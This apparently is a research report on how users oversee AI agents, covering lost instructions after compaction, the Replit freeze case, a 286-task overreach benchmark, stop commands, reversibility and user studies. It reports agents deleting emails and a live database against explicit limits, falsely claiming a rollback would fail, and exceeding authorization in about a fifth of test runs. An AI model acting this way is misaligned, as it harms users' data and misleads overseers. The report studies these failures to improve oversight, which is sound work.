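Losing the instruction raised the rate of unapproved deletions from 8% to 37%. When the user restated the limit in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. These results support Yue's account, although the experiment used one openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, and other models may do better.

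In a broader test, the summarizing programs kept only 17% of such limits on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. The researchers built many of the long conversations by joining unrelated ones, which probably made the limits easier to lose. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in real sessions with coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

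The likely reason is that a summary is meant to let the agent continue its task. Cleaning up an inbox is still a complete and sensible task without the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", so the agent carries on competently and the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Afterwards, Yue's agent wrote that it would make her request a permanent rule. OpenClaw keeps such rules in a file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. That should make the agent less likely to lose the rule, but the rule is still text and works only if the model follows it.

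### The Replit database

Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for a case in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app by describing it to Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

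Fortune (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes.

The word "freeze" suggests that the software has locked something. SaaStr says Replit's design at the time made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* contrasts a freeze "expressed as words the model could ignore" with the agent's real access to the live database. Repeating a warning may make the model more likely to follow it, but even eleven warnings can't prevent the model from acting.

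Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one and restricting the agent to the development database by default. Software now enforced part of Lemkin's limit. The company also announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed the agent's mistaken statement about the rollback. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it could not have known whether the data was recoverable. An agent can delete a database without knowing anything about the backups, though people may assume that whoever deleted something also knows whether it can be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

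### A test of 286 tasks

Both cases became news because they went badly, so they can't show how often agents go beyond what their users asked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases of overreach and wrote an "authorization contract" for each, containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that would exceed the user's authority.

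In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. An action could count as overreach even if it did no harm. Many of the limits were implicit in the request, whereas Yue and Lemkin had stated theirs explicitly.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, shopping, finance and healthcare. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 setups and 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately did not block the forbidden actions, so only the model's own judgment could stop the agent from taking them.

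Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol setup to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. The researchers conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is probably too pessimistic for everyday errands, because they modeled the tasks on cases where agents had overstepped and put some source of pressure into each. But they looked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so they would have missed any others.

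Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But asking may not have caused it, since agents might ask more often when the boundary is easy to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it first asked after its first forbidden action. The user was also played by a model instructed to refuse every forbidden action, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many such requests.

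Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They also did not overstep significantly less when the forbidden action would cause direct harm. In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). An ordinary pressure might be a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A user who worries only about hackers would therefore overlook a common cause of overstepping.

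### Does "stop" stop the agent?

Yue's messages probably failed because they were not yet on OpenClaw's list of stop phrases, not because of compaction. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw had a built-in "stop" command. If the user's whole message matches a phrase on the list, the software ends the task without leaving the decision to the model. Version 2026.2.24, published within days of her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of the commands she sent are on the list now. If they were missing when she sent them, the model received them as ordinary messages.

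A user still has to know that a phrase on the list works only when it is the whole message, as OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains. "Please stop" ends the task, but "stop deleting my emails" is not on the list. The extra detail would help a human assistant understand the request, but it prevents the software from recognizing the command. By default, the model receives a message like that at its next step and decides how to respond. With some other settings, the message waits until the task has finished.

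Even a recognized stop command may not end processes that the agent has started in the background. OpenClaw's instructions give a separate command for those. Users may also misjudge what their own device controls. Yue's phone only carried messages to the Mac mini, so switching the phone off would not have stopped the agent. If an agent runs on a company's servers, it might continue even after the user shuts down every device she owns.

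Stopping an agent, like withdrawing a permission, does not undo what the agent has already done. If the assistant has sent Sam's invitation, a stop command may prevent the restaurant booking but won't recall the invitation. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, canceling an agent's action does not remove data the agent has already copied.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They separate cases where nobody had a chance to step in from cases where somebody stepped in but the intervention failed. All 12 kinds occurred at both low and high levels of autonomy. What a user could stop or undo depended on how the product was set up as well as on the model inside it. A user who picks a cautious mode therefore can't assume that its stop button works better.

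*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using controls that operate outside the model's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also makes whoever runs the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. Many users may already expect all of this from the word "stop", but OpenClaw's stop command is meant only to end the task.

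### What a user can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides agents' actions into four classes: those the user can reverse exactly, those the user can compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from, and those that are irreversible. The table applies these classes to things an assistant might do.

| Action | Class | What the user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an email to the trash | Exact restoration, for as long as the service keeps it | Move it back | Any deadline she missed in the meantime |
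| Deleting an email permanently | Difficult recovery with a backup, otherwise irreversible | Look for a backup or ask the sender for a copy | Whatever nobody kept |
| Paying a deposit | Compensation | Ask for a refund or dispute the charge | Fees, delay, and the whole loss if the restaurant refuses |
| Publishing a post | Difficult recovery | Delete it and ask others to remove their copies | What people have already read or saved |
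| Giving a stranger her address | Irreversible | Ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger still knows where she lives |

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on other people. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible, and a deposit is irreversible in practice if the restaurant keeps it. The label on a button is also a poor guide to whether an action can be undone. An email removed with "Delete" may be easy to restore, but deleting a message that contains the user's address, as in the sale that Muse arranged, doesn't change what the recipient has already read.

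A chat interface can make an agent's actions look easier to undo than they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own information from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always restore the information to an earlier state by removing the later part of the conversation, but it can only partly reverse the changes. If an agent books and pays for a restaurant table and the user then rewinds the chat to before the booking, she may see no trace of it, while the restaurant still has her reservation and her money.

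Undoing changes can also cause damage. The Gemini CLI agent mentioned earlier had a working undo command but reversed its edits without checking for unsaved work. According to *Can You Undo It?*, restoring something safely requires a record of its earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested recovery method, and protection for any later work.

### If an agent has obeyed a hundred times

Suppose a user told her assistant to ask before paying, and it has asked all hundred times. If every payment carries the same independent chance *p* that the assistant fails to ask, then

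chance of a hundred successes in a row = (1 − *p*)^100

This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3%, so her record makes a failure rate above 3% unlikely. The rate could still be 1%, which would give the next hundred payments a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

The calculation also assumes that the next payment resembles the earlier ones. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted no emails without approval in 100 sessions, but did so in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction. The clean record was accurate for short conversations but did not predict the agent's behavior in long ones. Yue had the same problem with her test inbox.

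Zhang, Li and colleagues' results also suggest that failures were concentrated in certain combinations of task and setup. They ran 30 of their tasks three times in each of the 24 setups, and the agent exceeded its authority at least once in 24.3% of these 720 combinations. If each run had independently had a 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would have been about 47%. A user whose assistant has handled many dinners well therefore has fairly good evidence about how it will handle the next one, but much weaker evidence about how it will handle her first trip abroad.

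Her record may contain fewer real tests than it seems to. In 47 of the 75 sessions where compaction had removed the limit, the agent still deleted nothing. A user would have thought the agent was obeying her in those sessions, although it no longer had her instruction. Similarly, the assistant might have asked about some of the hundred payments even without being told to.

People often assume that a human assistant who has followed an instruction will keep following it, and they are usually right. Someone who has asked before every payment for a year is unlikely to forget the rule because the inbox has grown. With an agent, a long conversation or a model update can change the conditions under which it followed the instruction without the user noticing.

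She may reasonably expect the assistant to ask before the next similar payment. She can rely on a verbal limit where a failure would be easy to fix, such as an email moved to the trash. For permanent deletions or anything involving her address, a 1% chance of failure may be too high, and she would do better to remove the assistant's access or set the action to "never", if the product enforces that. A hundred successes don't prove that an enforced limit covers every way the assistant could take an action either, but she can find out which actions the limit applies to, and it won't disappear when the conversation gets long.

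## What users understand before and after experience

Experience can correct a user's wrong belief about her assistant only if she sees something that contradicts it. If she thinks it can book restaurants only in her own city, she finds out she was wrong the first time it books one elsewhere. But if she wrongly thinks a second model checks every payment, she may never find out, even after a hundred payments, because an unchecked payment looks the same to her as one the model approved.

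### First attempts

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people in the United States try two publicly available agents: OpenAI's Operator, which OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT's agent mode, and Manus. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a short talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer mostly declined to explain the interface. They were novices with agents, but 20 of them used generative AI tools daily or almost daily.

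Most participants managed the tasks, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple. But the researchers identified five barriers:

1. The agents' abilities did not match what people believed they could do.
2. The agents went ahead as if people already trusted them, without having given them a reason to.
3. The agents did not adapt to the different ways people wanted to work with them.
4. The agents produced more communication than people could comfortably handle.
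5. The agents were poor at judging their own abilities.

Only the first of these is a wrong mental model, but the fourth and fifth make a wrong model harder to correct. Manus showed a log of every action beside a live view of its computer screen, so users could easily miss a line that contradicted what they believed. A user who asked the agent what it could do might get a wrong answer.

Participants were generally impressed with both agents, even when they could not finish a task. People who are still impressed after a failure have little reason to ask which of their beliefs was wrong. Participants had only an hour, so the study can't show what they would have learned in a month. Nobody had to authorize a payment either, because the tasks ended in an itinerary, a slide deck or a budget. The results therefore concern what people thought agents could do, not what they thought a setting allowed.

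### What people expect an agent to ask about

People also differ in what they expect an agent to decide for itself. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, studied this at Apple with 20 employees of a large technology company. Participants typed requests to what they thought was a basic web agent, but a researcher in another room carried them out. Participants either booked a vacation rental or shopped online. The six tasks included an ambiguous request, a purchase and a message to another person. In one task the "agent" got stuck in a loop, and in another it picked the wrong option.

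Participants disagreed about what the agent should do when a request could mean two things. One compared the agent to a human assistant and said, "I would expect my assistant to know which city I am in." Another did not want the agent to guess which of two products they meant, because a user taken straight to one might never learn about the other. A third thought guessing was fine as long as the two options were similar.

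Users' expectations also depended on the task. People with a specific goal imagined giving one instruction and hearing back at the end, while people who were exploring wanted suggestions along the way. The same user could therefore expect her assistant to consult her when planning a holiday but not when booking a taxi, under the same settings. A product with a single "ask" option for both tasks would surprise her in one of them.

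Participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen. One said that watching the agent work gives "a perception that human still have control". Participants could press a button to interrupt the agent, but watching gives people real control only if they recognize a mistake in time to interrupt.

Cheng and colleagues selected people who had at least seen or read about such agents, so the participants were not newcomers. The study also recorded what participants wanted from an agent that was really a person, so their expectations could not be judged right or wrong.

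### Confidence and doubt among practitioners

*Let the Agent Do It?* provides the most direct evidence about experienced users. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, most of whom had used AI assistants for more than a year. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they did not. Yet 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it said it was.

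These percentages correspond to 84 and 72 people, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who understands agents well knows that they sometimes misreport their work and may doubt them for that reason. The 73.0% is harder to reconcile with another result from the same survey. Of the 107 people who answered the later questions, only 27.1% called agents transparent, while 62.6% called them partly or conditionally transparent.

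In the interviews, practitioners mainly understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning an agent displays. This may be what "full understanding" meant. One reported understanding only the output and "only observable things". Interviewees were less sure how an agent decides when to ask for permission, or what happens to their data. Technical training did not always help. One person who knew the basics of machine learning was still unsure what the coding tool did in the background.

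People learn a good deal from inspecting an agent's work afterwards. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning. But a list of changed files doesn't show that a permission granted last week is still in force. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and discovered that the permission covered other projects only when the agent changed them too.

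### Why people overrate their understanding

*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that people usually think they understand more than they do. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to believe they can explain how a familiar device such as a zipper works, but they rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it step by step. They mistake being able to use the device and see its parts for knowing how the parts produce the result.

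Agents seem likely to give users an illusion of understanding. They describe their work fluently, so a user who follows the description can feel that she understands the mechanism. They also usually succeed, and each success feels like confirmation of whatever she already believed. A user who has watched an agent edit hundreds of files knows what its edits look like, but may not know which ones would have triggered an approval prompt under another setting.

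The difference between the interviews and the survey fits this account. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, compared with about a quarter of the survey respondents. Interviewees have to say what they know, which tends to expose gaps, while survey respondents only have to pick an option. But the two groups were different people who answered in different formats, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. The survey also did not test anyone's knowledge, so it can't show how many of the 73.0% were wrong.

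People's reports of how careful they are are also unreliable. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. About a third (33.6%) admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the real share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first and then "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar, which sounds like habituation. Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Experience therefore affects people differently, and other people's bad experiences can influence them too.

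### How behavior changes with use

Usage records avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and experienced users let Claude run and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says, based on the same data, that experienced users don't intervene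 much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only about four percentage points.

Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the number can't be determined from these categories.

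The interruption rate also depends on how much Claude does in a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task well, not someone who has used Claude Code for a long time, so combining the two studies gives only an illustration. If turns also lengthened from five actions to 12 as users gained experience, five interruptions per 100 turns for new users would equal one per 100 actions, and nine per 100 turns for experienced users would equal 0.75 per 100 actions. Experienced users would then interrupt a larger share of turns but let more actions pass between interruptions.

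Part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people discovering the setting. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so a new user who had never looked at the settings would count as approving each action. The figures also predate Anthropic's release of automatic review in March 2026, so users who stopped approving actions did not have a second model to check those actions instead.

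### Four explanations

Several changes could produce the same two increases. The table lists four of them with the evidence that would favor each.

| Explanation | What changed | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Better-placed attention | Users learned which actions need checking | The same people catch a larger share of harmful actions than they used to, and interrupt fewer harmless ones |
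| Growing complacency | Users checked less because little had gone wrong | The same people catch a smaller share of harmful actions than they used to |
| Harder tasks | Users gave Claude longer and more difficult work | The increases disappear when tasks of equal length and difficulty are compared |
| Careful users staying longer | Users who seldom interrupted gave up the product | The average rises, but individual users do not change |

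Anthropic favors the first explanation, and some of its evidence supports it. Among its own employees, Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people stepped in less and got better results, they had probably not become careless. But the models and the product also improved over those months, and Anthropic's employees know its agent unusually well.

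Complacency could also explain both increases, even the rise in interruptions. A user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing at the prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it while it works only by interrupting, so she may interrupt more often than before and still stop it less often overall. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. Watching a reliable agent less closely is sensible up to a point, but it becomes complacency when the user extends her trust to tasks where the agent hasn't proved reliable.

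Some direct evidence supports the explanation that users took on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated the value of each Claude Code session by what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic also found that people interrupt Claude more often on complex tasks. Harder tasks could also explain the rise in auto-approval, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. However, the 27% rise is a change across all users over time, so it doesn't show that individual users took on harder work as they gained experience.

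The last explanation is that users who rarely interrupt are more likely to leave, which would raise the average interruption rate without anyone learning or changing their behavior. Suppose that 25 of 100 new users interrupt 11% of turns and the other 75 interrupt 3%. If everyone takes the same number of turns, the average is 5%. If all 25 frequent interrupters stay but only eight of the others do, the average rises to about 9%. This example needs an extreme dropout rate, and to explain both increases, the people who stayed would also have to be the ones most inclined to turn approvals off.

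The most experienced users in these data are unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published its results on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a product this heavily may have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic could test the last two explanations with its existing records by comparing the same people's early and late sessions on similar tasks. Separating better-placed attention from complacency would be harder, because that depends on which actions deserved an interruption. Reviewers would have to grade a random sample of actions, including those the user let pass, without knowing whether the user had interrupted. If experienced users mostly interrupted actions that the reviewers considered harmful, and let few other harmful ones pass, that would be good evidence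 of skill.

### From approving to reviewing

Interviews show more fully what replaces approval. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The paper distinguishes four forms of oversight, which the table applies to the dinner with Sam.

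| Form of oversight | What developers did | What a user could do for the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions | Set payments to "never" before asking for anything |
| Planning together | Revised the agent's plan, split the work into small pieces | Agree on the restaurant and the price before the assistant books |
| Monitoring in real time | Glanced at the action log, stopped the agent if it seemed stuck | Watch it fill in the booking form |
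| Review afterwards | Read the changed code, ran tests | Check the confirmation and the sent invitation |

Experienced developers rarely watched an agent at work and relied mostly on review afterwards. Their attention went largely to the time before and after the agent acted, so "from approving to monitoring" is a misleading description of this group. Dhanorkar and colleagues think participants rarely watched because they split their work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

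A year later, 69.2% of respondents to *Let the Agent Do It?* said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task. These were different respondents, and agents may have been doing longer tasks by then. But 40.2% said they let an agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could select several answers, so some evidently do both, depending on the task.

The developers had learned some useful things about their agents from experience. One had a sense of what the agent nearly always got right and what it often got wrong. Another had noticed that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent began doing things nobody had asked for, and attributed this to the amount of text it was handling. Users can learn about this behavior by watching the agent, because the results are visible.

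The developers had learned much less about the settings, which people have no particular reason to open if they are getting good results. One developer used the default mode and had not explored the configuration. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, although controls were available.

The developers had also adopted shortcuts for reviewing. Many treated an agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that its code was correct, or skimmed its summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, some just trusted the agent. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

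These shortcuts save a lot of time and are probably right in most cases, much like the valve theory of the thermostat. Relying on the plan is the riskiest shortcut, because an agent can depart from the plan without the plan changing. If the assistant planned to book a table for two but booked one for four, a user who checked only the plan would approve of the result.

### From developers to consumers

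Most of this evidence comes from people who build software, but some of it probably applies to everyone. Like developers, consumers have to judge an agent by what they can see, and they usually see less. Their attention also fades with repetition, and an agent's visible mistakes can make them more careful, as the phone-app experiment and the survey by Wu and colleagues showed.

People's ability to direct an agent may depend less on their profession than one might expect. Anthropic found that among Claude Code sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software-related occupations ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the subject made more difference than a software job. Someone planning a dinner with a friend, for example, knows the friend, her own budget and her calendar, so she is well placed to notice a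 bad booking. Anthropic's success rates, however, don't measure whether people knew what the agent was allowed to do.

Consumers almost certainly learn more slowly than Claude Code users, who spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A consumer who gives her assistant three tasks a week would need about four months to reach 50 sessions and nearly five years to reach 750. By then, the product's settings would have changed many times, and much of what she had learned would be out of date.

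Developers also have better ways to find out that they were wrong. They can test code before anyone uses it, compare it line by line with the previous version, and often restore that version if they don't like the result. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that oversight of agents may change more slowly or differently in other fields. A consumer often can't undo what her assistant has done. Checking afterwards helps her learn about the agent but does little to prevent harm, so she has more reason than a developer to set limits in advance.

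Newcomers may also give up before they learn much. When a Claude Code session ran into trouble, people who knew little about the task abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Someone who abandons a task knows that it failed, but not whether her request, the agent or a setting caused the failure.

In February, Anthropic described new users who started with approval prompts and turned them off later, after seeing which actions the agent proposed. This pattern may be disappearing, because many new users start with automatic review under Anthropic's current defaults. The prompts were tedious, but they showed newcomers that a request to arrange dinner could involve reading messages, changing a calendar and spending money. A user who starts with automatic review may first learn this when the agent does something she did not want.

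## Testing understanding and designing for it

A company could test what a new user believes about her assistant and find her mistakes before the assistant surprises her. Researchers have several ways to test such beliefs, and each can miss a mistake that another would catch.

### Ways to measure a mental model

Interviews and drawings let people describe a system in their own terms, which can bring out beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. In Kempton's interviews, for example, Bill compared his thermostat to a gas pedal. The reading list of a recent workshop, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), includes a study in which people drew the environments surrounding conversational agents such as Alexa. A user who drew her assistant without a second model would reveal a gap in her understanding that she might never mention. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how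 overly agreeable chatbots mislead novices, points out that interview data can't support a quantitative analysis of how people's mental models change. People may also make up a theory on the spot because an interviewer has asked for one.

Comprehension questions are easier to score and compare, but *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, because people can guess or recognize an answer they could not have produced. Asking people how confident they are helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, participants rated their confidence in true and false statements before and after they used a chatbot.

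Guessing is much harder when people have to explain a setting in their own words. In an earlier study that Google researchers cite, fewer than half of respondents could accurately explain a browser's security warning this way. But this method favors articulate people, and somebody has to judge whether an answer shows understanding or only repeats the label, as when a user says that "always allow" means the assistant is always allowed.

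Researchers can also describe a situation and ask people what the software will do. This is the most direct test of a mental model, but people can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Believers in the valve theory, for example, correctly expected a lower thermostat setting at night to save fuel. The question may also draw attention to a detail, such as an unfamiliar recipient, that people would overlook in daily use.

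Ratings of satisfaction and perceived control can't replace any of these measures. Participants in Yan's experiment felt about equally in control under designs that allowed very different amounts of overreach. A user whose wrong belief has never caused her trouble also has no reason to give the product a low rating.

### A prediction test with ten scenarios

Suppose the assistant arranging dinner with Sam follows these rules. It can read messages, change the calendar, write to people in its user's contacts and pay up to $50, all without asking. It asks before making a larger payment, writing to anyone else or giving out the user's address. It refuses to post in public or delete anything permanently.

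Two users, Ana and Ben, read the settings page and then predict what the assistant will do in ten situations. Their mistakes are in bold.

| Situation | What the assistant does | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Sam's messages to find a free evening | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Add the dinner to the calendar | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Move a haircut to make room | Acts | **Asks** | Acts |
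| Send Sam the invitation | Acts | **Asks** | Acts |
| Pay a $40 deposit | Acts | **Asks** | Acts |
| Pay a $120 deposit for a larger table | Asks | Asks | **Acts** |
| Email the restaurant, which is not a contact, about an allergy | Asks | Asks | **Acts** |
| Give a taxi company the user's address | Asks | Asks | **Acts** |
| Post about the dinner in public | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Permanently delete an old invitation | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

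Both score seven out of ten. Someone guessing at random would average 3.3 and reach seven only about 2% of the time, so both probably understand a good deal.

Ana expects three prompts that never come. She may not discover that the assistant has paid the $40 deposit until she reads her bank statement. Ben expects three actions to go ahead, but the assistant holds them for his approval. He may come home to find it still waiting for his answer and the larger table gone. That is annoying, but he can see what went wrong and still has his $120.

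A company should report both how many of the assistant's actions people wrongly expected it to ask about or refuse, and how many of its prompts and refusals they wrongly expected to be actions. Ana's figures are three out of five and zero out of five, and Ben's are the reverse. An average score alone would not show which problem users had, and subtracting one kind of error from the other would give zero for a group split evenly between people like Ana and people like Ben. Ana needs to learn when the assistant will act without asking her, while Ben might only need a notification that it is waiting.

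The mix of scenarios also affects the score. Someone who answered "asks" every time would score three here, but eight on a test where eight of the ten situations produced a prompt.

Testers should determine the correct answers by running the software, because menus can be wrong, as "Needs approval" was about drafts. Where automatic review makes the result unpredictable, the test should let people answer that either result is possible.

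### Redesigned warnings

The largest tests of redesigned prompts come from web browsers. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described how they redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, which users had mostly been clicking through. They wanted people to understand the warning, or at least to turn back if they didn't. They removed technical terms such as "certificate" and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

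A survey with 7,537 responses compared the new warning text with the old. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: malware, or a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49.2% chose the hacker, the correct answer, compared with 37.7% with the old text. Random guessing would have produced about 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% chose bank statements with either text, and most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

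The new design changed behavior far more. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In a field experiment, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. The new text in the old design raised it only to 32.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

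So people can act more cautiously without understanding much more. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, and some of the people who turned back must have avoided a harmless site. That is tolerable for a warning most people see once a month or less. But an agent's prompts mostly concern actions the user wants, so a layout that steered them toward "deny" every time would make the agent useless.

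Clearer text may work better elsewhere. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* reports that a more plainly worded Firefox warning met the company's goals, which included comprehension and safe behavior.

Some designs make people look at the important detail before they can continue. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that disabled the risky button until the person had waited, moved the mouse over the detail or retyped it. They recruited people online to review games, and one game's website asked them to install software. For some participants, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". The better designs reduced unsafe choices by up to half.

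The researchers then tried to wear down people's attention. Participants spent two and a half minutes clicking "yes" on the same dialog as often as they could, until a line of its text changed and told them to press "no" to finish early. When the dialog was plain or only had a highlighted line, at most 20% noticed the change immediately, compared with 44% to 74% for the designs that slowed people down. The experiment lasted five minutes and involved no danger, so it can't show how people would respond after a year of such dialogs.

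A longer pause was not necessarily better. In a related test with permission requests, adding another five seconds led people to grant fewer permissions, but the reduction was as large for harmless permissions as for dangerous ones. These dialogs provide the closest evidence on countdowns, but it is only loosely relevant because they delayed the user's click, whereas an agent's countdown would delay the action and then let it go ahead if the user did nothing. No experiment with agents appears to have tested a countdown.

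Varying a warning's appearance can also slow habituation, as the brain scans by Anderson and colleagues and the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues suggest. But the students in the phone experiment had learned beforehand which permissions to refuse, so the changing warnings only helped them apply a rule they already knew.

### Explanations, training and displays

People can learn how an AI system works if they have time and a reason to. In 2012, Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained to some users of a music recommender how it chose songs, then had people use it for several days. Participants quickly formed sound mental models, and those whose models improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. In a 2013 study, the researchers found that an explanation's completeness mattered more than its accuracy in every detail, though people lost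 trust in badly oversimplified explanations. However, someone who adjusts a music recommender soon hears the result, and a bad song does little harm, while the user of an agent may wait weeks for a situation that tests her belief about what it will do.

Driver training also changes beliefs, but not always for the better, as Singer and Jenness found with their two courses about the same car. Drivers often overlook mode displays, and those who notice them still need to know what the named mode does, so displays can't replace training.

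### Reviewing an agent's plans and steps

An agent can show its plan before it starts, which should give a user who reads it a better idea of what will happen. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. The participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. Some could edit the assistant's plans, some could step in while it carried them out, some could do both and some neither.

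Editing helped when a plan was clearly broken. One plan combined two actions in one step, so the assistant always missed a transaction. When people could edit the plan, the assistant completed the task correctly 10% to 13% of the time. But people also edited plans that were already perfect, and on average made them worse. On one of these tasks, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not step in later.

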